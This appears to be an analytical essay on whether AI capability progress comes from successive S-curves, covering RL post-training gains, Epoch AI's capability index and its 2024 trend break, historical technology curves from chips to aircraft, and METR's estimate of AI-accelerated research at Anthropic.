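Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with a smaller change in how they think. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Claude 3.6 did not add extended reasoning, so its 2.9-point gain presumably came from other post-training improvements. Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained another 7.6 points, which again suggests that most of the early gain came from RL and longer thinking together.

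### The models since October 2025

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 captures the jump to reasoning, which a developer can make only once. To judge how much post-training adds after that, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model on text from after its training data ended and fitted

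capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly improvement among models with equal losses, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than a lower loss.

That half includes more RL, better RL, longer thinking and any tuning aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, Ivanov's estimate may be too high for closed models. He also says that the result may not transfer to them. Still, the result suggests that post-training kept contributing long after the first reasoning models, including during the nine months after Ord's forecast.

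Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the closed model GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a pretraining loss little better than GPT-4's. Its public score in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is 152.0, five points above that of o3, which was released eight months earlier. o3 had gained 4.4 points on o1 in only four months. OpenAI's gains at nearly constant pretraining loss may therefore have been slowing by late 2025, as Ord's argument implies, but two intervals with such uncertain scores can't establish a trend.

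Progress then continued without any obvious pause. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 176.4 on Anthropic's index, 27 points above o3, or about 17 points a year. This contradicts Ord's forecast if it is read as predicting a general slowdown. But OpenAI's pretraining had also improved sharply, a change Cotra and Denain date to early 2026, so we can't attribute this progress to RL, and it doesn't contradict what Ord said about the price of more RL.

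Anthropic's models provide a cleaner comparison. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a loss of 0.250 and scored 169.9, according to 机器之心. Two months later, Fable 5.1 had a loss of 0.248 and scored 174.6. The score rose 4.7 points with almost no change in loss, nearly a year after Ord expected RL to be close to its practical limit. Anthropic tests its models in their best internal configuration, so some of the gain could come from longer thinking, and a single pair of models may not be representative.

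If both models are among the majority that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the improvement didn't come from increases in RL compute as large as those Ord considered unaffordable. Better methods and tasks are a more likely source, as Epoch AI suggested in February. Anthropic now trains in thousands of RL environments, each a type of task with its own way of giving rewards, and it can improve or replace them without making the training run much larger. Ord could therefore be right that multiplying RL compute is no longer worth what it costs, even though RL is still producing gains. To test that directly, someone would have to publish RL compute and scores for several versions of one recent model, with reasoning length held constant.

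## Did earlier technologies advance through successive S-curves?

People who expect new methods to keep arriving in AI usually point to older technologies, especially computer chips. Some of these technologies improved steadily for decades while the methods behind them changed, but others stopped improving. Researchers who examined individual technologies found few smooth S-curves. Successive S-curves can produce many kinds of growth, depending on when each curve starts and how high it rises.

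### Adding S-curves together

Suppose that a new method arrives every T years. Each one follows a logistic curve of the same steepness k, and each has a ceiling r times as high as the last. If method n has a ceiling of rⁿ and reaches its midpoint in year nT, the total in year t is

F(t) = Σ rⁿ / (1 + e^(−k(t − nT)))

where the sum runs over every whole number n, past and future. T years later, each method has reached the stage its predecessor had reached, but with a ceiling r times as high. Therefore

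F(t + T) = r × F(t)

and the total grows by a factor of r every T years without end, even though every method in it levels off.

This works only if r lies between 1 and e^(kT). If r is 1 or less, the contributions of the infinitely many past methods add up to infinity. The upper limit comes from future methods. A logistic curve far below its midpoint grows by a factor of e^(kT) in T years, so among methods that have barely started, each has reached a fraction of its ceiling that is smaller by that factor than the previous method's. If ceilings rose by more than that factor from one method to the next, the methods furthest in the future would contribute the most today, which makes no sense.

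In the base schedule, r = 4, T = 2 years and k = 2, so each method takes 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The method at its midpoint in year 0 has a ceiling of 1, the next has a ceiling of 4, and so on. The table compares this schedule with two alternatives. In the first, the method due in year 4 arrives two years late, which delays every later method by the same amount. In the second, every method from year 2 onwards has a ceiling of 1.

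| Year | On schedule | Two-year delay | Equal ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 232 | 58.0 | 4.8 |

On schedule, the total quadruples every two years, so it doubles each year on average. Growth alternates between about 91% and 109% a year, a variation that would be hard to notice on most charts.

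With the delay, growth drops to 14% between years 3 and 4. The growth rate then recovers fully, but the total stays at a quarter of what it would have been without the delay. If only that method is late and the rest arrive on time, the total in year 4 is less than half of what it would have been, but it has almost caught up by year 8. A late successor therefore causes a lasting shortfall only if later methods depend on it.

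If the curves have equal ceilings, the total rises by 0.5 every year, which is a 37% increase in the second year and less than 12% in the eighth. Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps mean steady exponential growth. AI capability indexes tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so methods that each add the same number of points may each be multiplying some underlying quantity by the same factor.

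The timing also determines how smoothly the total grows. If each curve is three times as steep, a method goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about nine months, and growth is then slow until the next method takes off. The total still quadruples every two years, but it can grow by 18% in one year and 238% in the next.

In practice a new method often replaces the old one instead of adding to it. Counting only the best method at each moment still gives growth by a factor of r every T years, for the same reason. But in both versions the regular arrivals and rising ceilings are assumptions. The calculation can't explain why engineers would come up with a new method every two years, or why it would be four times as good.

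### Market shares, effort and computing power

The S-curve came into the study of technology mainly as a curve of market share. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, asked how quickly a new product takes over from an old one that meets the same need. If f is the new product's share of the market, their model is

f / (1 − f) = e^(c(t − t_h))

where t_h is the year in which the new product reaches half the market and c sets the speed. This is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. It has only two constants, so in principle a forecaster can work out the whole takeover from its early years.

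*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) describes 17 cases, collected by Fisher and Pry, of one technology replacing another. Fisher and Pry measured how long each new technology took to go from 10% to 90% of the market. Synthetic rubber took 58 years to do this against natural rubber, while detergent took a little over eight against soap in Japan. Once the timescales were adjusted for these differences in speed, all 17 cases fell close to the same S-curve. The main exception was rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort was made to speed up the switch to synthetic.

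Close fits like these are weak evidence about performance. A market share can't exceed 100%, so its growth must level off as a takeover nears completion, however fast the product is still improving. The list also included a takeover that had hardly begun. The paper projected that plastic would be halfway to replacing metal in cars in 1981, ten years after it was published, but most car bodies are still metal.

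The model could also handle several technologies in a row. Cesare Marchetti applied it to wood, coal, oil and gas as competing energy sources. According to Peterka and Fleck, he used American data from before 1940 to calculate oil's market share up to 1970 with an error of less than one percent. A later chart of world energy was less accurate. It showed coal continuing to decline while gas replaced oil, but two decades later coal had persisted at the expense of gas. The chart also included a future source called "Solfus", a possible mixture of solar power and nuclear fusion, so its makers had drawn the next curve before anyone knew what the technology would be.

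Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, changed both axes in his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), which plots a technology's performance against the effort that companies put into it. He expected the curve to be S-shaped and to flatten near a physical limit. He thought established companies often lose to newcomers because they keep spending on an old technology after its curve has flattened, when they should have moved to a new one. The RL charts in the debate about AI derive directly from Foster's version, with compute as the measure of effort.

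The idea of successive S-curves that most people have in mind when they talk about AI comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted the calculating speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. He expected computing as a whole to keep growing exponentially because he thought a new technology would take over as the old one neared its limit.

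He also offered a reason. Better computers help engineers to design the next ones, and growing sales pay for more of the work. In his simplest model, the power of computers V is proportional to what engineers know, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to the power of computers:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both quantities grow exponentially. This plausibly explains why progress might lead to faster progress. However, the equations include no ceilings and no successive technologies. They also assume that a given amount of knowledge and computing power always produces the same amount of new knowledge, and someone who expects a plateau would reject that assumption. The chart is the only evidence for the claim that a successor arrives whenever one is needed.

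### Modis's objections

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that every exponential trend in nature eventually turns into an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he tried to estimate how much growth is left when a trend starts to look explosive. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start exceeds it by a fraction f/(1 − f) of its value. At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which Modis considers hard to miss, so a trend that still looks exponential must be below about 13% of its ceiling.

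He set the lower limit at 10% of final size, arguing that anything smaller would not seriously affect society. Together, the two limits imply that an apparently explosive trend can grow only another seven- to tenfold. The lower limit seems wrong for computing. In 1993, when personal computers were already changing office work, Intel's Pentium chip had 3.1 million transistors. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, about 18,000 times as many.

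Modis makes a better argument, which is that chains of curves usually have slow periods between the curves, and that the chain itself may follow a larger S-curve. The stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases over three centuries, but there was a limited number to find. Italy built its railways in three waves, and that also came to an end. In the sum above, r can't stay at 4 forever, because each new method adds less than the one before toward the end of the larger curve.

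Whether progress slows between curves depends on how much they overlap. In the example with k = 2, the next method starts growing before the last one levels off, so the total hardly pauses.

Kurzweil and Modis interpret shorter gaps between new technologies in opposite ways. Kurzweil claimed that the time between major ones was halving every decade, and concluded that progress was accelerating. In Modis's model, the smaller curves also get shorter after the midpoint of the larger one, so shrinking product cycles suggest that a technology is nearly used up. The average growth rate of the sum is ln(r)/T, where r is the factor by which each new curve raises the ceiling and T is the time between curves. If methods that each raise the ceiling fourfold start arriving every year instead of every two, the total goes from doubling each year to quadrupling. If they arrive every year but each raises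 the ceiling by only half, the total grows by 50% a year, which is slower than before. Counting new methods, in AI or elsewhere, can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down without a measure of how much each one adds.

Kurzweil's forecast for computing was too high and Modis's was too low. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of that period cost $1,599 and performed roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision. Even allowing for faster, less precise arithmetic, the forecast was too high by more than a factor of ten. Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow at most eightfold from its level in about 2012. Intel's largest chip that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M1 Max had more than eight times as many within a decade, though it also contains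 a graphics processor.

### What happened to individual technologies

In two 1992 papers, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School used the history of disk drives to examine Foster's advice. The first paper dealt with components such as the heads that read and write data. Manufacturers disagreed about when the conventional heads would reach their limit. Some switched early to a newer kind, while others kept improving the old heads far beyond what their competitors had thought possible. The companies that switched early gained no clear advantage.

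The apparent ceiling of a technology was therefore often specific to one company. Christensen added that predicting a plateau can cause one, because a company that believes an old technology is finished stops investing in it. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, a better training recipe raised the same model's performance ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments.

The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers had an advantage in changing the overall design of a drive, but not in changing its components. Each new generation of smaller drives at first held less data than established customers needed, and would have looked like a failure for several years on a chart of capacity alone. Manufacturers sold the drives to people building smaller computers, who cared more about size, and the drives later improved enough to take over the older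 markets too.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, tested the theory on a broader sample of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory, monitors and printers. The theory predicts that a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, improves along an S-curve, overtakes the old one once and stays ahead. Sood and Tellis found that performance usually stayed flat for long periods and then jumped suddenly. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never crossed.

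Sood and Tellis give an example from lighting. Gas-discharge lamps stopped improving and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Anyone fitting an S-curve ten years into that period would have concluded that gas discharge had reached its ceiling.

Some of the unevenness comes from the measurements, since measured performance changes only when somebody launches a better product. But this can't explain two decades without progress. The researchers later proposed a model called Step And Wait, which describes a technology by the size of its jumps and the time between them. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested the model on 25 technologies and found that it predicted their progress better than several popular alternatives, including smooth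 growth curves.

Sood and Tellis also criticized earlier work for relying on circular definitions. If we call something a new technology because it starts a new curve, then every technology that keeps improving will turn out to be a series of S-curves. In AI, better training tasks for RL could count as extending an existing paradigm or starting a new one, so anyone who decides after seeing the results can always find another S-curve. A fair test needs a definition of a paradigm that doesn't depend on the shape of its returns.

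### Long steady trends

Studies of cost show much smoother progress. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For a series of past years, they fitted six formulas to the data available by then and forecast the later costs.

Two simple formulas predicted costs well. The first is a general version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It assumes that a product's unit cost falls by a constant percentage every year. The second, Wright's law, assumes that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts by a small margin. The computer industry followed the same kind of path as the other industries,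 but faster.

The two formulas performed almost equally well because production itself usually grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−m/g)

so the two laws are then equivalent. Suppose that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%. If production doubles every two years, costs fall by 10.6% a year, but if it doubles only every four years, they fall by 5.4%. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Past data therefore can't easily tell us whether these trends would have continued if production had stopped growing.

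Under Wright's law, each additional unit produced lowers the cost by less than the one before, so all of these steady trends involve diminishing returns to effort. Costs kept falling at a constant rate because companies kept multiplying their output, just as an AI model's score can rise steadily while developers keep multiplying compute.

Not every technology improved. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and compared three that generate electricity. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. Nuclear power appeared at about the same time as solar, but its electricity became two or three times more expensive. Coal costs about what it did in 1890. Farmer and Lafond find that trends tend to persist, though the trends differ between technologies and coal's was a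 lack of progress. They also find that breaks in these trends are not large or common enough to make forecasts useless.

The steady trends can coexist with the irregular steps because the studies measured different things. Sood and Tellis followed the performance of a particular technology, while Nagy and colleagues followed the cost of a unit, such as a transistor, as manufacturers changed almost everything about how they made it. Many separate improvements can average out into a fairly straight line even if each one arrives as a jump, as Redwood Research suggested for AI time horizons.

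The cost data support the idea of successive S-curves only indirectly. None of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tested has a ceiling, and a steady overall trend could come from overlapping S-curves, irregular jumps or continuous small improvements to one method.

### Computer chips and fast aircraft

Computing hardware is the most impressive example of new technologies arriving in time to sustain progress, and they usually arrived early. Engineers invented the transistor in 1947, when electronic vacuum-tube computers were only a few years old, and the integrated circuit about eleven years later, when transistor computers were still new. The older technology was still improving each time, so progress did not stall for long.

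The later record is less tidy than Kurzweil's chart. By the mid-2000s, chips ran so hot that manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds much, and single processors began to improve more slowly. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. Programmers also moved suitable work to graphics chips, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once and later became the main hardware for AI. These changes kept total computing power per dollar rising, but only for work that programmers could divide into parallel parts. Long calculations that they couldn't divide gained speed more slowly than before.

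Airspeed records followed a similar pattern until the 1970s. In 1939 the record for propeller aircraft stood at 755 km/h. Propellers lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound, so the next advances came from jet engines. Jets raised the record to 976 km/h in 1945, 1,822 km/h in 1956 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. In 1976 an SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 3,530 km/h, only 6% faster, and nobody has beaten that record.

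Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the end of the series to the last engines reaching their limit at about this speed and to a lack of enough economic or regulatory support for something better. The second reason was probably more important, because faster methods already existed. The rocket-powered X-15 had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, although rocket planes don't qualify for the record. In 2004, NASA flew a small uncrewed aircraft at almost ten times the speed of sound, using an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air.

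Few people had a reason to pay for faster aircraft. Air resistance rises steeply with speed, so faster flight needs much more fuel. Friction with the air also heats the aircraft so much that Lockheed had to build the SR-71 mostly out of titanium. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and missiles could deliver weapons faster than any bomber. Supersonic airliners were expensive and noisy. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, and Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a replacement.

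Cost explains much of the difference between chips and aircraft. A new generation of chips usually made the same calculation cheaper, which attracted more customers and helped pay for the next generation, even though each new factory cost more than the last. A faster aircraft made the same journey more expensive. AI has so far been closer to chips in this respect, since the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. But a series of S-curves can end, as it did with aircraft, even when engineers know how to make the next improvement, if nobody finds it worth the price.

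### The technologies that nobody studies

Most of this evidence comes from technologies that did well. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten years of data on both cost and production, with no missing years. This rule was reasonable for their purpose, but it tends to leave out products that failed early, because nobody makes or records them for long enough. They note that production rarely fell much for the technologies they included. Kurzweil selected well-known computers, which were unlikely to be worse than their predecessors.

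Fisher and Pry's model has the same bias. It assumes that a new product with a few percent of the market will go on to take the rest, which is nearly always true in a collection of successful takeovers. Nuclear power shows how this assumption can mislead. Peterka and Fleck used its expected takeover of the energy market as an example for their forecasting methods in 1978, when it looked like the natural successor to oil and gas, but it still supplies only a small share of the world's energy.

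The choice of measure adds another bias. Calculations per dollar has improved more smoothly than clock speed, so someone looking for an example of unbroken progress will naturally pick it. To estimate how often successors arrive in time, a researcher would need to list every technology that was improving quickly in, say, 1950, choose a measure for each before looking at what happened next, and follow them all to the present. None of these studies did that. The success of computer chips therefore shows that a long chain of successors is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one is for AI.

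## Did reasoning models restart AI progress in 2024?

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are the clearest case of a possible successor S-curve in AI. Calling them a restart requires that progress slowed before them and sped up afterwards, and that someone identified the method before its effect on the trend was visible. Epoch AI's index of model capability clearly shows faster growth, but the evidence of an earlier slowdown is weak, and growth seems to have picked up a few months before the first reasoning model came out.

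### What counts as a new paradigm

Nobody can test the S-curve view if people may decide what counts as a new paradigm after seeing the results, because they could explain even a slowdown by saying that the next paradigm was late. Sood and Tellis criticized this circularity in earlier work on technology. Finding a break in a trend and then looking for its cause has a similar weakness, because AI companies announce new methods so often that one will fall near almost any date.

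A stricter criterion avoids this. A method counts as a new paradigm if it gives developers a new use for compute that they can scale up while holding older uses fixed, and if someone described it that way before its effect on overall progress was visible. RL on reasoning meets this criterion because OpenAI's announcement of o1 plotted accuracy against both RL compute and thinking compute, long before there was enough data to look for a break. Better training tasks for RL and the recipe changes in the ScaleRL experiments don't meet it, because they make existing uses of compute more effective. Such improvements can still matter a great deal, and if they were enough to keep the field growing, growth would continue without a new paradigm.

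### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to compare models that mostly took different tests, since a benchmark that was hard in 2023 is useless for comparing the best models of 2026. It treats each benchmark as having a difficulty D and each model as having a capability C, on the same scale. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer fits all the values together, and models that took both old and new benchmarks link the two. Two models fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

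On two hypothetical benchmarks with difficulties of 120 and 140, and with a = 0.1 for both, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 73% and 27%, and GPT-5 would score 95% and 73%. A later model at 170 on the index would be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it would score only four points higher than GPT-5 on the easier benchmark. Scores on each benchmark follow their own S-curve, and the index removes the flattening at the top.

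The index therefore has no ceiling, but its straight lines depend partly on this formula. Stretching the upper part of the scale would bend the lines upwards without changing the models' ranking. Benchmark designers also write new tests in response to the latest models, and developers train for the latest tests. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this could bias the index towards straight lines.

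### The break in 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that set a new record on release. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and found that 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

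Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used two standard measures that penalise a model for its extra constants. The two-line model scored better on both. Across 2,000 random resamplings of the 17 records, it scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. The size and date of the break are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and from March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date.

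That last date is more than three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so taken literally, the analysis dates the speed-up too early for them to have caused it. One reason not to take the date literally is that the analysis required its two lines to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump, two joined lines could only approximate it by starting to climb faster before it happened.

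The other reason is a probable dating error. The analysis gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 data lists two versions of this model, one from May 2024 at 127.2 and one from September 2024 at 132.7. The earlier analysis seems to have given the May release the September version's score, which would also make the frontier appear to rise too soon.

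In April 2026 Epoch AI tried a fairer comparison. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, used them to predict the next six months, and repeated the test with progressively more of the record. Across the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizons, the best predictor was separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the September 2026 data, their line starts about 4.7 points above the other, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate.

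Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted some of the measures well, so there may have been no sudden break. A fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Those conditions are unlike what developers train for, but WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

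Even if the break is real and dates from September 2024, it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, longer thinking and the writing of reasoning text all arrived within a few months of each other. Its labels are also rough, because the 2026 update counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The faster trend therefore includes the effect of whatever else has improved since then.

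### Was there a slowdown first?

Epoch AI's update gives the ordinary models that set records before reasoning took over. These are some of them:

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |
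| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |

The record rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, but progress may not have stalled, because GPT-4's score could be off by four or five points in either direction. If its true score was 121, near the bottom of its interval, the record rose by more than five points that year. OpenAI was also well ahead of its competitors in 2023, so the small measured rise partly reflects how long they took to catch up with GPT-4.

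If there was a stall, it ended before reasoning models arrived. The record rose by 3.5 points in the less than four months between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of about 11 points a year. Ordinary models then kept up that rate until GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reports 6 points a year for ordinary models, but that figure averages a flat year and a fast one. The rate in the fast year was not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. Some of the later ordinary models may have used techniques from reasoning research, but that probably doesn't explain the gains of spring 2024.

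### One speed-up at two companies

The frontier belongs to whichever company has the best model at the time, so a change in that company's progress can look like a change in the whole field. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024, which put the company in the lead. Anthropic's trend didn't change in 2024 but steepened in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two.

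This would be odd if the whole field had received two separate boosts, because after two doublings the frontier should be moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost, from large-scale RL on reasoning, and that Anthropic got it a year later. In that case, the frontier's speed would double only once, when the first company's did.

Epoch AI's September 2026 data are broadly consistent with this, but the size of each change depends on which models are used as endpoints. The rates below use the first and last model of each period.

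| Company | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

OpenAI's early rate is low because it starts from GPT-4's score, which is high and uncertain. OpenAI then gained 7.6 points in five weeks with o1-mini, so its record looks more like a large jump followed by steady growth than a doubling of pace. Anthropic's later rate depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. If the period ends 12 days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate falls from 22 to 16 points a year and the speed-up almost disappears.

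Anthropic's history also raises a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor, but the trend didn't steepen until about eight months later. The explanation could still hold if Anthropic used only a little RL at first and expanded it later in the year, but outsiders don't know when that expansion happened. Google's public models don't show a doubling. Google's best score rose by about 16 points a year between December 2023 and February 2025, while the company was catching up, and by 13 points a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

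### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another possible cause of the later speed-up is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR investigated this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate over the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

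Different ways of analysing the same scores gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. METR can't say publicly what they were, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. One Anthropic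 researcher quoted in the assessment favours an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted.

The shape of Anthropic's speed-up is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the company's public models alone could show a single jump with no change of slope, when it introduced a larger class of model called Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. dprkay fitted both a jump and a change of slope, which matched the data quite well, with the slope rising 1.63-fold instead of 1.9-fold. In that version, a bigger model accounts for part of the speed-up METR measured. dprkay also points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor.

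AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it doubled Anthropic's pace. Ajeya Cotra, who is on METR's staff but didn't take part in the assessment, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If both contributed equally before and compute growth hasn't changed, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives these two equal weight, so progress in methods grows with the square root of researchers' work, and tripling that progress takes nine times as much work.

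She allows for a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The two estimates are close, which gives the AI explanation some support, but researchers' impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence, and the exponent of one half is an assumption.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

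AI coding tools can't explain the 2024 break. Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, dates the break to at least 18 months before those tools made any real difference to researchers. The dispute is about Anthropic's speed-up and whether it will last.

| | Large-scale RL reached Anthropic late | AI is doing more of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a company's speed-up | When it expands RL | Some months after it gets capable research agents |
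| Later course | One step up in pace, then a slowdown as RL gets expensive | Further speed-ups as the models improve |
| OpenAI since late 2025 | No second speed-up | A second speed-up, if its tools are about as good |
| Effect of taking the tools away | Little change | Much slower progress |

The timing suggests that RL, or some factor other than AI's help with research, started the speed-up. dprkay notes that a better research tool should take a while to affect the index, because researchers have to learn to use it and the next model has to finish training. Anthropic's faster trend starts in October 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. METR's account is compatible with this, since METR credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high now. Both explanations could therefore be right, with RL starting the speed-up and AI's help with research sustaining it.

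*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, used the RL explanation to forecast that the fast pace of recent progress would end in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Popst similarly says the acceleration may be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. A further speed-up through 2027 would be evidence against both views.

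OpenAI is the most useful comparison, but its public scores don't clearly show the second speed-up that the AI explanation predicts. They rose by about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 21 points a year from there to GPT-5.5 Pro. But GPT-5 had scored only 0.3 points lower than GPT-5 Pro two months earlier, and dividing the record at GPT-5 instead gives rates of 15 and 16.5 points a year, which is hardly a change. The frontier as a whole was still on Epoch AI's straight line in June 2026.

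Data on how OpenAI's researchers work are mixed. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI's own report on its research shows that its researchers' token use has grown about tenfold since July 2026 and that lines of code per contributor have also multiplied, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this plateau as evidence against METR's conclusion, because a similar boost from AI should be visible at a company with similar models. However, the experiments may have become larger or better chosen, so their number is a poor measure of progress. OpenAI's pretraining did improve sharply in 2026, but *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes that to two years of delayed research coming together at once.

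The best test would be for a company to withhold its newest models from some research teams for several months, then compare how much compute each team's discoveries saved. Short of that, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their quarterly RL compute and the dates when researchers got each internal model. METR saw some data of this kind at Anthropic, so Anthropic could settle part of the question by lifting redactions.

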